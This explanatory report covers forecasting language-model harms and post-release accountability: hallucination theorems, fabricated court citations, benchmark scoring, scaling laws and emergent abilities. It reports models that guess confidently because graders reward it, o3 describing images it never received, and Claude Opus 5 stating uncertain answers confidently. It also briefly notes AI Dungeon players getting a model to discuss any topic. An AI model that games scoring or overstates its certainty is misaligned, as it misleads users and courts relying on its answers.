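# Predicting the harms of large language models before release, and accountability after it

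## What would it mean to predict a language model's harms?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and continues it, a fragment at a time, by computing which continuations are probable. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known products that run on such models. People use them to write software, draft letters, ask about symptoms and prepare court papers. The same products also produce false statements, help some people commit fraud, and occasionally behave in ways that surprise the companies behind them. Engineers, lawyers and regulators disagree about how much of this a company could know before it releases a model, and about what it owes people afterwards. Legal writers call the first question *ex ante* (before the event) and the second *ex post* (after the event), where the event is usually a model's release and sometimes a particular harm.

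Some participants in the debate think foresight is too unreliable to base rules on, while others think developers could foresee much more than they do. They disagree partly because "predict" can mean different things. A company may know that its model will cause a certain kind of harm without knowing how often, or know how often without knowing who will be harmed. The differences between these kinds of prediction are easier to understand once one knows how a model is made.

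### From raw text to a product

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides model development into six stages, which overlap in practice. Developers first collect text from across the internet and clean it, removing duplicates and some harmful material. They then pre-train the model to predict the next word of a passage, over billions or trillions of examples. After each error, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model continues text fluently but is not yet very useful as an assistant.

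Post-training turns it into one. Developers train the base model further on examples of good answers, reward outputs that human raters prefer, and, in subjects such as mathematics, reward answers that a program confirms are correct. They alternate this training with tests until the results meet their specification. A pre-deployment evaluation is any test of a model's abilities or behaviour before release. Some evaluations are fixed sets of questions, called benchmarks. In others, called red-teaming, people try to make the model misbehave. Leading developers usually publish a selection of the results in a system card, a safety report that accompanies the release. It is often the fullest account outsiders have of what the developer knew at the time of release.

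A model is only one part of a product. ChatGPT, for example, is a system in which OpenAI combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and filters that block some inputs and outputs. Deployment means making such a system available for real use, whether to the public, to paying customers or only to the developer's own staff. Some developers keep the weights on their own computers and let others send queries. Others publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and which nobody can recall. In the last stage, developers gather feedback and issue updates, so a forecast that held for the version released in March may not hold for the one people use in June.

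Nobody has to write down what a language model is for at any stage, whereas a medicine has a list of conditions it treats. A model's pre-training text ranges from law reports to recipes to computer code, and the same weights give it some competence at all of them. Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023) point out in *Auditing Large Language Models* that one organisation typically trains and releases the model and many others adapt it to their own applications, which makes its risks hard to assess apart from the setting. Users add further uses when they type requests that nobody has typed before. Bengio and colleagues use the term "open-ended domain" for an environment with so many possible situations that developers typically cannot anticipate and test them all. Size and training data allow forecasts of a model's general performance, but Mökander and colleagues caution that its performance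 on a specific task can still be unpredictable.

### Hazard, harm and risk

*Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes hazard, harm and risk, which everyday speech groups together as "danger". Its examples of hazards, or potential sources of harm, are bleach and swimming pools. Harm is the bad outcome itself, such as a chemical burn or a drowning. Risk combines the probability that a hazard will cause harm with the severity of that harm. A chemical plant therefore poses a greater risk in a crowded district than in a desert, an example from *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries.

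A language model's tendency to produce plausible but false statements, called hallucination, is a hazard. Whether it causes harm depends on what people do with the output. An invented court case does not harm a novelist who asked for one. Derczynski and colleagues observe that such false claims do harm only when somebody presents them as true. A test of the model by itself measures the hazard, but predicting the risk also requires facts about the world outside the laboratory.

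Perset and Aranda define an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. The harms they list are injury to health (including mental health), disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. The definition covers deliberate misuse and use for purposes the maker never intended. An event that could have led to harm but did not is a near miss. The OECD definition of "hazard" includes near misses, which blurs the line between an event and a standing source of danger, so it is clearer to use "hazard" only for the source.

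Suppose a chatbot invents a precedent and a lawyer pastes it into a brief. If a colleague checks the precedent and removes it before the brief is filed, that is a near miss. If the brief is filed and the client's case suffers, it is an incident. It is harder to classify a brief that wastes a judge's afternoon but does not hurt the client. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports that judges do complain that invented citations distract them from the merits.

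### Kind, rate and case

An unusually well-documented example of what each sort of foresight involves comes from the courts. In 2023 two New York lawyers were resisting a motion to dismiss their client's injury claim against the airline Avianca. Their research subscription gave them poor access to federal decisions, so they used ChatGPT. Their filing cited at least six decisions that did not exist, according to *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of rulings on such filings. When the court and the other side questioned the citations, the lawyers at first stood by them and submitted what they presented as copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also produced.

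**Foresight of kind** is knowing what type of harm will occur. After *Mata v. Avianca*, any company that released a chatbot could know that it would invent some legal citations and that some people would file them in court. How useful this knowledge is depends on how narrowly the type of harm is defined. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* describes a case in which ChatGPT invented police testimony and the court fined the lawyer who used it. A prediction of "invented citations" would have narrowly missed this case, while a prediction of "false statements" would have covered it along with nearly everything else a chatbot can get wrong, giving an engineer very little to work with.

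**Foresight of rate** is knowing how often the harm will occur. A developer might ask a model a large set of legal questions before release and count the answers that contain an invented case. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools, even though those tools look up documents before they answer. The figures describe products of that time and don't show how often today's hallucinate. They also come from the researchers' questions, which differ from the public's.

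The number of court decisions is yet another quantity. Bloomberg Government put Charlotin's tally at an estimated 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. By 17 May 2026 Charlotin had identified 1,455, and by November the total had passed 2,000, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). More people may be using models for legal work, and judges may have become quicker to check, so the increase doesn't prove that models invent more than they used to. With few exceptions, Charlotin includes only decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so the tally omits fabrications that nobody noticed.

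A little arithmetic shows how the quantities relate. Let *N* be the number of answers that contain legal citations, *h* the share of those with at least one invented case, and *f* the share of the faulty answers that somebody files unchecked. The expected number of bad filings is then

*N* × *h* × *f*.

Suppose a model gives ten million answers (*N*), 5 in every 1,000 contain an invented case (*h*), and one in 1,000 of those faulty answers reaches a court (*f*). That makes 50,000 faulty answers and 50 bad filings. If a better model halves *h* but use triples, the courts receive 75 bad filings, even though each answer is more reliable. Before release, a developer can estimate *h*, at least for the questions it thinks to ask, but it can only guess at *N*. Testing the model alone won't reveal *f*, because *f* depends on the habits of lawyers and litigants.

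**Foresight of case** is knowing which output will harm whom. No one at OpenAI could have named the two lawyers in *Mata*, or known that their legal research subscription was inadequate. Even with a perfect forecast of 50 bad filings, no one could tell which of 50,000 faulty answers would lead to them. Similarly, a road authority can forecast next year's deaths fairly well without being able to name one driver who will die, and it still builds crash barriers. Whether the harms of language models are as steady in kind and rate as those on roads is an empirical question.

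### Who can know what

Four parties are involved between a model's training and any harm that results. The developer trains the model. The deployer puts it into a product or service, such as a research tool for law firms. The user types the request and acts on the answer, and the affected third party bears consequences without having used the system. The meanings of these terms vary. In Bengio and colleagues' glossary, "AI developer" covers anyone who designs, builds or adapts a system, including deployers who modify one. One company may fill two roles, as OpenAI does when it trains a model and runs ChatGPT on it.

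Developers hold most of the evidence about the hazard. They know what data went into the model, what safety problems came up during training and how it scored on internal tests. Bengio and colleagues note that much of this is not disclosed. A deployer knows less about the model but more about how it will be used. The maker of a legal tool, for example, knows that customers will file the tool's output in court, and can test it for that use. Often, though, no such specialist is involved, since people who submitted hallucinated material to courts were most often using chatbots, according to Digital Journal's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).

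Although users are badly placed to estimate how often a model makes errors, they are very well placed to find individual ones. A lawyer can look up a citation and learn within a minute whether it is correct, which the developer could not have learned from a year of testing. Checking requires skill and access, however, and Hicks reports that most of the court decisions involve people representing themselves, who often turn to these tools because they cannot get a lawyer.

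Third parties usually know least. In *Mata* they included the client and the real judges whose names appeared on fake opinions. Derczynski and colleagues consider outside groups especially vulnerable when a generated text describes them, because these groups have no say in the process and may not know that the text exists.

### Four duties

Accountability after release consists of the duties to watch for harm, report it, fix its cause, and compensate those who suffered it. What each duty requires depends on how much of the harm anyone could have predicted.

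Monitoring a released model is easier when the developer already knows what kind of harm to look for. If it expects invented citations, it can search for them in samples of real conversations. If it doesn't know what to expect, it has to collect complaints that it can't yet classify. When an open-weight model runs on other people's machines, the developer may see no conversations or complaints at all.

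*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) proposes 29 criteria for describing an incident, seven of them mandatory, so that governments and organisations can learn from harms elsewhere and prevent repeats. If a developer has forecast the rate of a harm, incident reports can help to show whether the forecast was accurate, provided somebody also knows how much use produced those reports. Reports may also be the first sign of a kind of harm that the developer did not forecast. Near misses are worth reporting for the same reason, particularly when the harm itself is rare.

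Repair may mean retraining the model, adding a filter or withdrawing the product. If a harm was predictable in kind, the obvious complaint is that the developer should have done some of this before release. If it was not, the speed of the repair matters much more. As Bengio and colleagues point out, a few models underlie applications in many sectors, and fixing a problem after deployment disrupts the operations that depend on them.

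Prediction has its most direct legal weight in claims for compensation, since negligence generally depends on whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have foreseen harm of that sort. Insurers need to predict the rate of harm to set a premium. After a loss, a claimant has to show that a particular output led to it. The judge in *Mata* punished the two lawyers and their firm with a $5,000 penalty but compensated no one, and OpenAI was not a party. How to divide responsibility between the company that trains a model and those who build on it was unresolved when Mökander and colleagues wrote in 2023. Three years later, Bengio and colleagues still found it uncertain whether existing liability law was adequate.

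## Can hallucination be predicted?

Hallucination is the easiest of a language model's harms to predict in general terms. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes it as a fundamental challenge for all large language models, including OpenAI's own, so developers can expect any new model to state some falsehoods. Since 2024, theorists have also tried to predict from the training data which facts a model will get wrong and how often. They have partly succeeded, but mostly for models at a stage of training that few users encounter.

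### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) uses the example of a sentence saying that a woman called Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. The web holds countless similar sentences, but no program could learn from them whether this one is true, because one person's lunch can't be inferred from another's. Such facts, which Kalai and Vempala call arbitrary, differ from sums, which follow from a rule that a model can learn.

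A base model, which has only been pre-trained, imitates its training text, so it will write about people's lunches roughly as often as people do. Some of these sentences will repeat what was in the data. Nearly all the new ones will be false, because there are many more possible lunches than lunches people actually ate.

Kalai and Vempala estimate how many facts will be new using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher logs 100 sightings, and 20 of them are of species logged only once. The chance that the next bird belongs to an unlogged species is then about 20%. Similarly, the share of facts that appear only once in the training data indicates how much the data have missed. Kalai and Vempala proved that a base model's hallucination rate on arbitrary facts can't be much lower than this share, provided the model meets a condition called calibration. If half of all lunch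 reports in the training data appear once, at least about half of what such a model writes about lunches will be false.

Kalai and Vempala see no statistical need for a model to make up article titles, since a title usually appears in many places, such as its author's CV and several indexes. The same presumably goes for a leading precedent that hundreds of judgments cite, though not for a minor order that only one website carries. The theorem therefore doesn't fully explain the fake cases in court filings, which are the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as another possible cause of made-up titles, since a model has to fit a lot else into its weights.

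### The Is-It-Valid problem

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind OpenAI's article, extended the result to all kinds of errors and to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". It starts from the idea that writing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them.

They set up a recognition task called Is-It-Valid. Half of the statements in it come from the training distribution, which they assume to be free of errors. The other half are errors, drawn at random from all the plausible ones. The task is to label each statement valid or invalid. Any base model can do this, after a fashion: look up the probability it gives to the statement, and label the statement valid if that probability exceeds a threshold of 1/|E|. The model's rate of errors when it writes then obeys

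err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where

- err is the share of the model's own output that is erroneous;
- err_iiv is the share of statements it mislabels in the Is-It-Valid task;
- |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements among all plausible ones;
- δ (delta) is the gap between how often the model's output lands above the threshold and how often real text does.

The model labels a statement valid if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, so a model that labels many false statements valid also writes many false statements. When the model rejects a true statement, it has given a statement found in real text a probability at or below this threshold. If δ is small, the model writes such low-probability statements about as often as they occur in real text. True ones can make up at most |V|/|E| of its output, since there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability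 of 1/|E| or less. The other low-probability statements it writes must be false. The factor of 2 appears because true and false statements each make up half of the task.

Suppose a model is asked for the birthdays of people its training data never mention, and it always names a date. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is about 0.3%. With no pattern to learn, the model labels dates as right or wrong no better than chance, so err_iiv is one half. The bound then gives an error rate of at least 99.7% minus δ. Picking dates at random would give almost the same rate, 364 errors in 365.

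In real training data, Einstein's birthday appears many times, and large models seldom get it wrong, while an obscure person's may appear once, in an obituary. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The full theorem subtracts corrections for chance, which come to about two percentage points with 100 million training examples and leave a floor of 18%, again less δ. Kalai and colleagues also proved that a suitable training method can get close to this floor. For facts of this sort, a developer could therefore in principle forecast the best achievable rate before training anything, by counting the facts that appear exactly once in the data. Outsiders rarely have the data they would need to do the same.

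### What the theorems assume

Some of the assumptions make the bound lower than it would be in practice, such as the assumption that training text contains no errors. Real training text does contain errors, and a model that copies them will do worse than the bound. The most important assumption is calibration, which keeps δ small. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gave a 30% chance. The theorem needs only a weak version of this, at a single threshold, and Kalai and colleagues show why pre-training tends to produce it. If a model gave too much or too little weight to the statements above the threshold, rescaling that weight would improve its predictions, and pre-training adjusts the model to predict better.

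Post-training has other goals. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 show good calibration on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it. Kalai and colleagues therefore claim that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. They point out that a program with a database of answers, a calculator and the reply "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate, though its conversation would be very limited.

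Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, a review of research on accountability, draw the stronger conclusion that hallucination must be "governed rather than waited out". They combine Kalai and Vempala's theorem with a result from computability theory that any model must hallucinate on some inputs. The theorems alone don't support this conclusion, because the first applies to calibrated models, which the assistants people use may not be, and the second doesn't show how often people will type the inputs that cause hallucination. Their advice may well be right, but the case for it depends on measured error rates.

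Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, showed that giving up calibration isn't enough to keep a model from hallucinating in Kalai and Vempala's framework. Hallucination depends on whether the model ever produces a statement that is absent from its training data, which they call innovation. If the data are all true, a model can't hallucinate without innovating. A model that does innovate hallucinates with probability at least 1 − K/|U|, where K is the largest possible number of true statements and |U| is the number of possible statements missing from the data. This bound is close to 1 because false statements vastly outnumber true ones. It doesn't depend on calibration or the number of training documents, so more data alone won't prevent hallucination in a model that innovates.

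Das and Srivastava tested the idea on very simple models trained on 2,350 customer reviews. The share of output that judges rejected closely followed the share that was new, but the judges decided only whether a text could pass as a review and did not check facts. The proof also assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That assumption fails for a calculator, which can correctly answer sums nobody has written down before, and for a language model that has learned a rule. The result is best read as applying to arbitrary facts.

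Even with these limits, the theory is more useful to a developer than a general warning that the model will make mistakes. It identifies errors the model is likely to make, on details that follow no pattern and appear in few sources, including facts about little-known people. Some people have sued for defamation over what a chatbot said about them.

### Why assistants guess

A finished assistant can say "I don't know", and Kalai and colleagues argue that it doesn't do so more often because of how benchmarks are graded. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for abstaining. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns zero. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests will end up with models that guess.

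OpenAI gives an example from two of its models on its SimpleQA benchmark (*Introducing SimpleQA*), which sorts answers to factual questions into correct, incorrect and not attempted. The first three rows below are OpenAI's percentages, and the scores are calculated from them.

| Per 100 questions | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24 | 22 |
| Wrong | 75 | 26 |
| No answer | 1 | 52 |
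| Score if errors cost nothing | 24 | 22 |
| Score if each error costs 1 point | −51 | −4 |
| Score if each error costs 3 points | −201 | −56 |

On the usual scoring, o4-mini scores higher than the other OpenAI model despite making almost three times as many errors. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model in the question itself to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake. The penalty is one point at *t* = 0.5 and three at *t* = 0.75. Under this rule, guessing raises the score on average only when the chance of being right exceeds *t*. Penalties can also favor declining to answer too much, since a model that declined every question would score zero, which is higher than either OpenAI model's score. Readers therefore also need to see the number of right answers.

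Kalai and colleagues based this explanation on an argument about incentives. They didn't train otherwise identical models under the two scoring rules to see whether the second hallucinated less. The explanation does fit failures unrelated to rare facts. *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) cites an OpenAI test in which the company's o3 model answered 86.7% of the time when asked about images that the testers had deleted. Hetzscholdt thinks developers tolerate this because users notice and criticise a refusal, while a made-up answer looks like success.

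### Rates in late 2026

Some evaluators have since changed their scoring. In version 4.0 of its main index, the testing company Artificial Analysis dropped MMLU-Pro, one of the nine benchmarks with no credit for abstaining, and added AA-Omniscience, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. Jackson, Keating and colleagues built the new test from 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software (*AA-Omniscience*, 2025). Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses the same subtraction for its tests without web search, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of one of the company's system cards.

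Claude Fable 5.2 leads the late 2026 results on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, with 79% of questions right and a net score of 67. It therefore got about 12% wrong and left about 9% unanswered or partly answered. Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", defined as wrong answers divided by all the questions the model failed to get right. For Fable this is 12 out of 21, or about 57%. The 12% and 57% figures are both correct, so anyone comparing models needs to know which measure is being used.

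Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%. Carbon's figure is the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't get right, though Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, presents it as a rate on factual questions in general. Voss lists Carbon among the models that got at least 45% right, so its wrong answers make up at most about 2.3% of all questions. Carbon achieves this by answering less, and must have declined or only partly answered between a fifth and just over half of the test. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, is third at 8%, which fits OpenAI's remark that it can be easier for a small model to know its limits.

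Progress over the year was fast. In November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). By April 2026, the top net score on Artificial Analysis' page was 33. The score of 67 came on a version of the test from which the company had removed questions that had become too easy.

Individual releases are much less regular. By OpenAI's figures in the table above, gpt-5-thinking-mini made about a third as many errors as the older o4-mini. The whole improvement came from declining to answer more often, since the newer model got slightly fewer questions right. By contrast, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on questions without search, gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and had a slightly lower net score. A developer that assumed the new model would have the old model's error rate would have been wrong in both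 cases, so developers have to measure each new model, which they can do before release.

Search reduces hallucination, but the evidence on how much is weaker. *Enterprise AI Hallucinations Now Have Layered Controls* (Blake, 2026) cites a study by the company First Page Sage in which web retrieval combined with extended reasoning brought hallucination rates down to 8.6%. It also gives OpenAI's figures for GPT-6.1 Terra, whose factual error rate on internal benchmarks fell from 53.6% to 16.7%, still about one response in six at its low reasoning setting. These numbers come from different questions and definitions, so comparing them with Fable's 12% wouldn't isolate the effect of search. Kalai and colleagues also note that the incentive to guess remains when search finds nothing reliable.

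None of these percentages measures how often ordinary users encounter hallucinations, because test writers choose harder questions than most people usually ask. Developers can estimate that rate more closely by having an unreleased model respond to real past conversations.

### The single answer

Knowing how often a model hallucinates doesn't help much in predicting a particular answer. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, requesting a date only if the model knew it. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. Kalai was born in the autumn, so all three were wrong. According to the theory, an error on such a question is very likely, but nobody could have predicted which date the model would give or whether someone would rely on it.

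More evidence is available once a user has asked a question. Chaturvedi and colleagues describe a method that puts the same question to a model several times and groups the answers by meaning. If ten replies to a medical question split seven, two and one, the disagreement is a warning sign, and a deployer could have a person check the answer. The method misses errors that the model repeats consistently. A model's prose also doesn't always show its uncertainty. Anthropic found a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure about. Comparing repeated answers gives only limited foresight, because it can warn of a harm moments beforehand but not before the model's release.

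### Do lower rates mean less harm?

Court cases provide the best running count of hallucinations that reached someone other than the user. Voss reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had identified 1,598 US cases involving AI-fabricated citations, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one of them, lawyers who had submitted 15 nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations received sanctions of more than $110,000, over twenty times the penalty in *Mata*.

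That is about 1,400 new cases in a year, at least seven times as many as in the year before, while models were becoming more reliable on tests. Suppose that *h* in the formula *N* × *h* × *f*, the share of answers with an invented case, halved over the period. Then the product of the number of legal answers (*N*), the share of faulty ones that people file unchecked (*f*) and the share of those that courts spot must have grown about fourteenfold. Some of that growth is surely better detection. Court decisions also lag behind the technology, so many of the 2026 cases involve models that their makers have since replaced. The count doesn't prove that total harm rose sevenfold, but it doesn't support the idea that better models had already reduced it either.

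Trust makes *f* especially hard to predict. A lawyer whose chatbot gets one citation in five wrong might soon learn to check 95% of them, leaving 1% of all her citations both wrong and unchecked. If a new model gets only one in 50 wrong and she checks only half, the figure is still 1%. The tenfold improvement saves her a lot of time, but just as many wrong citations reach the court. Chaturvedi and colleagues warn that fluent answers invite reliance whether or not it is warranted, which suggests that people could check less even without good evidence that a model has improved. Large fines may lead lawyers to check more.

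Lower hallucination rates are still useful because they mean fewer bad filings for the same amount of use and checking. But promising less total harm would also require evidence about how much people use the model and check its output, and most of that evidence arrives after release.

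## Can emergent capabilities and behaviours be predicted?

All large language models hallucinate, so developers know to test for it. Emergent abilities and tendencies are harder to anticipate because nobody designed them and smaller or earlier models did not show them. A developer with no reason to expect a new ability may not test for it, and may release the model with safeguards suited to a weaker one. Researchers have worked longest on predicting abilities, and they can now forecast some test scores to within a few percentage points. Predicting how training will change a model's tendencies is newer and much less precise.

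### Scaling laws

What developers predict best about a new model is its loss. This is the average of −log q over a passage, where q is the probability the model gave to the token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues showed that loss falls along a regular curve as developers increase the size of the model, the amount of training text and the computing power. Researchers call such a curve a scaling law. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used form, which in slightly different letters is

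L = E + A/n^α + B/d^β

where n is the number of weights in the model, d is the amount of training text, and E is the loss that would remain however large both became. Researchers estimate the five constants (E, A, B, α and β) by training small models. Suppose α comes out at 0.3. A model with ten times as many weights then has about half the A/n^α term. The B/d^β term stays the same, so making a model bigger helps less and less unless its developer also finds more text.

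These forecasts can be very accurate. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023) describes how OpenAI predicted a key overall measure of GPT-4's performance from small models that together took about 0.1% of the resources GPT-4 needed.

People use models for specific tasks, however, such as adding up invoices or writing code. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) argued that developers could not foresee such specific abilities. One of its examples is GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in several sizes. The versions with fewer than 6 billion weights added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time, a version with 13 billion did so 8% of the time, and the largest, with 175 billion, did so 80% of the time. Someone who had tested only the small versions would have seen almost no sign of the ability. The paper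 compares this to the weather, where a single day is harder to forecast than the average for a season. Loss is an average over an enormous range of text, and three-digit sums make up very little of it.

Abilities can also go unnoticed after training because nobody has tried the prompt that would reveal them. Ganguli and colleagues cite AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, whose players found ways to make it discuss any topic. According to Bowman, researchers discovered only several months after GPT-3's wide public release that it did better on hard problems when asked to write out its reasoning. A better scaling law would not have revealed these abilities, because scaling laws forecast performance on tasks that someone has already chosen.

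### Do abilities appear suddenly?

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues defined an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. Bowman summarises their data on 202 tasks from BIG-Bench, a broad collection of language tests. Larger models did better overall, but on individual tasks performance could rise gradually, rise abruptly, stay level, get worse or go up and down. Bowman concluded that a laboratory training a larger model was "buying a mystery box". It could expect valuable new abilities but say little about which ones, or how to prepare to release them responsibly.

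In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the sharp jumps came largely from the way researchers scored the tests. Many tests give credit only for an answer that is right in every token. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long, and the model has the same chance of getting each one right, whatever happened with the others. Its chance of getting the whole answer right is that figure multiplied by itself ten times:

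| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

As accuracy per token rises from 50% to 80%, the test score stays low. Between 90% and 99% accuracy, the score rises sharply, from 35% to 90%. A test that gave partial credit would show steady improvement.

GPT-3's improvement at arithmetic looks less sudden when measured per digit. If a model must get each digit of a three-digit answer right independently, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to about 22%, 43% and 93% accuracy per digit. This calculation is rough, because real errors are rarely independent, but it suggests that the ability was already growing in models that appeared to fail the test.

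Schaeffer's explanation made the jumps less mysterious, but test scores are still hard to forecast because small errors in predicting per-token accuracy become large errors in the predicted score. A forecaster who expects 97% accuracy per token when the truth is 99% will predict a score of 74% instead of 90% on ten-token answers, and 5% instead of 37% on hundred-token answers.

Finding the underlying curve is also difficult. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* that models with similar loss can have sharply different abilities, so general loss is a poor substitute for the curve. If researchers test small models directly on a hard task, all of them may score close to zero, which leaves no trend to extend. Some tasks also follow irregular curves. Lourie and colleagues cite an earlier finding that as few as 39% of tasks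 scale reliably, and judge that well-chosen metrics reduce the irregularity but don't eliminate it.

Strict scoring is often the right choice. A program with one wrong line may not run, and a court can't use a citation that is only mostly correct. When the share of fully correct answers rises from 35% to 90%, people can do things with the model that they couldn't do before, even if its accuracy per token improved gradually.

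### Better forecasts of test scores

Several groups made progress on these problems in 2026. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, found a way to get useful information from models that score near zero. They show a small model part of a worked solution and record how its score rises as they reveal more. The score rises smoothly, and a longer hint has much the same effect as a larger model. Suppose that revealing half the solution helps as much as ten times more training computation. A small model with half the solution then gives a preview of how a model trained with ten times the computation will do without any hint. Slightly simplified, their formula is

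accuracy = σ(aC + bH + c)

where C is the logarithm of the computation used in training, H is the size of the hint, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Researchers fit the constants a, b and c to small models at many hint levels. For the forecast, they set C to the size of the planned model and H to zero.

The method worked well on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The largest model in the experiment solved 25.9% of them. Van Adrichem and colleagues forecast that score to within 3 percentage points, using only models trained with at most a thousandth as much computation. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same models gave a forecast 13 points too low. Across several model families and three tests, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

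Patel and colleagues have the model read an expert's solution instead of writing its own. At each token, they record how closely the model's predictions match the expert's solution, for example whether the expert's token is among the model's five most likely. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still assign high probability to the right steps when it reads them in context. They used the first 80,000 training steps of one 7-billion-weight model to forecast its scores on ten tests after 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as many. Their average error was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from loss and 5.5 for forecasts from the amount of computation. However, one of the older methods did better on five of the ten tests, and all the forecasts concern a single training run.

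Some earlier predictions may have failed because researchers tuned their small models too little. Lourie and colleagues trained models of 4 million to 34 million weights, tiny by current standards, and varied settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each step. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they found no reliable scaling law. With 64 combinations the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models are much more sensitive to these settings than large ones, so with too little tuning their results are mostly noise.

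But their law predicts loss, and they assume that two models with the same loss have the same abilities. Evidence supports that assumption only for models trained on the same data. Developers often change their training data between models, and when they do, they can't rely on the assumption.

Forecasting is easier once a model exists, because its scores on different tests are closely related. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 models on 133 tests and found that two numbers per model account for most of the differences in their scores. Scores on five well-chosen tests are enough to predict a model's other scores with a median error of about 4 points. For newly released models, using only data from before their release, the median error was 4.8 points. The method can't predict the scores of a model that hasn't been trained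 yet. The findings do suggest that Bowman's mystery box holds fewer surprises than it might, since a model that is good at competition mathematics is usually good at programming too.

All these methods require a test of the ability being predicted, and forecasts from small or half-trained models also require worked solutions. Researchers have tried these methods mostly on mathematics, science and other subjects with clear right answers. Van Adrichem and colleagues hope safety teams will use hints to predict when larger models will acquire dangerous abilities. A team would first have to decide which abilities to worry about and write problems that measure them.

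### How well have people forecast progress?

Companies and governments also rely on human judgement, particularly on broad questions where there is no trend to extrapolate. Early forecasts were far too low. Bowman describes a competition in the summer of 2021 in which experienced forecasters predicted the best scores on two tests for each of the next four years. They had access to experts and could win money. Within a year, models had substantially exceeded the scores forecast for 2024.

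Forecasts for 2025 were better, according to the research group Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The biggest error was on Cybench, which tests hacking skills, the area where accuracy matters most for planning safeguards. The median forecast there was 20 points too low.

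Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored a wider range of forecasts against 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters underestimated progress the most, although superforecasters have the best record on geopolitical questions. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders mostly overestimated it slightly. Anyone who took a company leader's "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate. Todd's own estimates, published in March 2025, of what models would be able to do by the end of 2026 also proved too low.

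The two assessments are compatible because Epoch AI looked at forecasts for the end of a single year on tests whose recent trend everyone could see, while Todd included longer forecasts and vaguer questions. The errors mostly run in one direction, so a developer that plans its safeguards around the typical forecast should expect some abilities to arrive early. But these forecasts concern the best model anywhere, so they don't help a developer much in predicting what its own next model will be able to do.

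### Emergent misalignment

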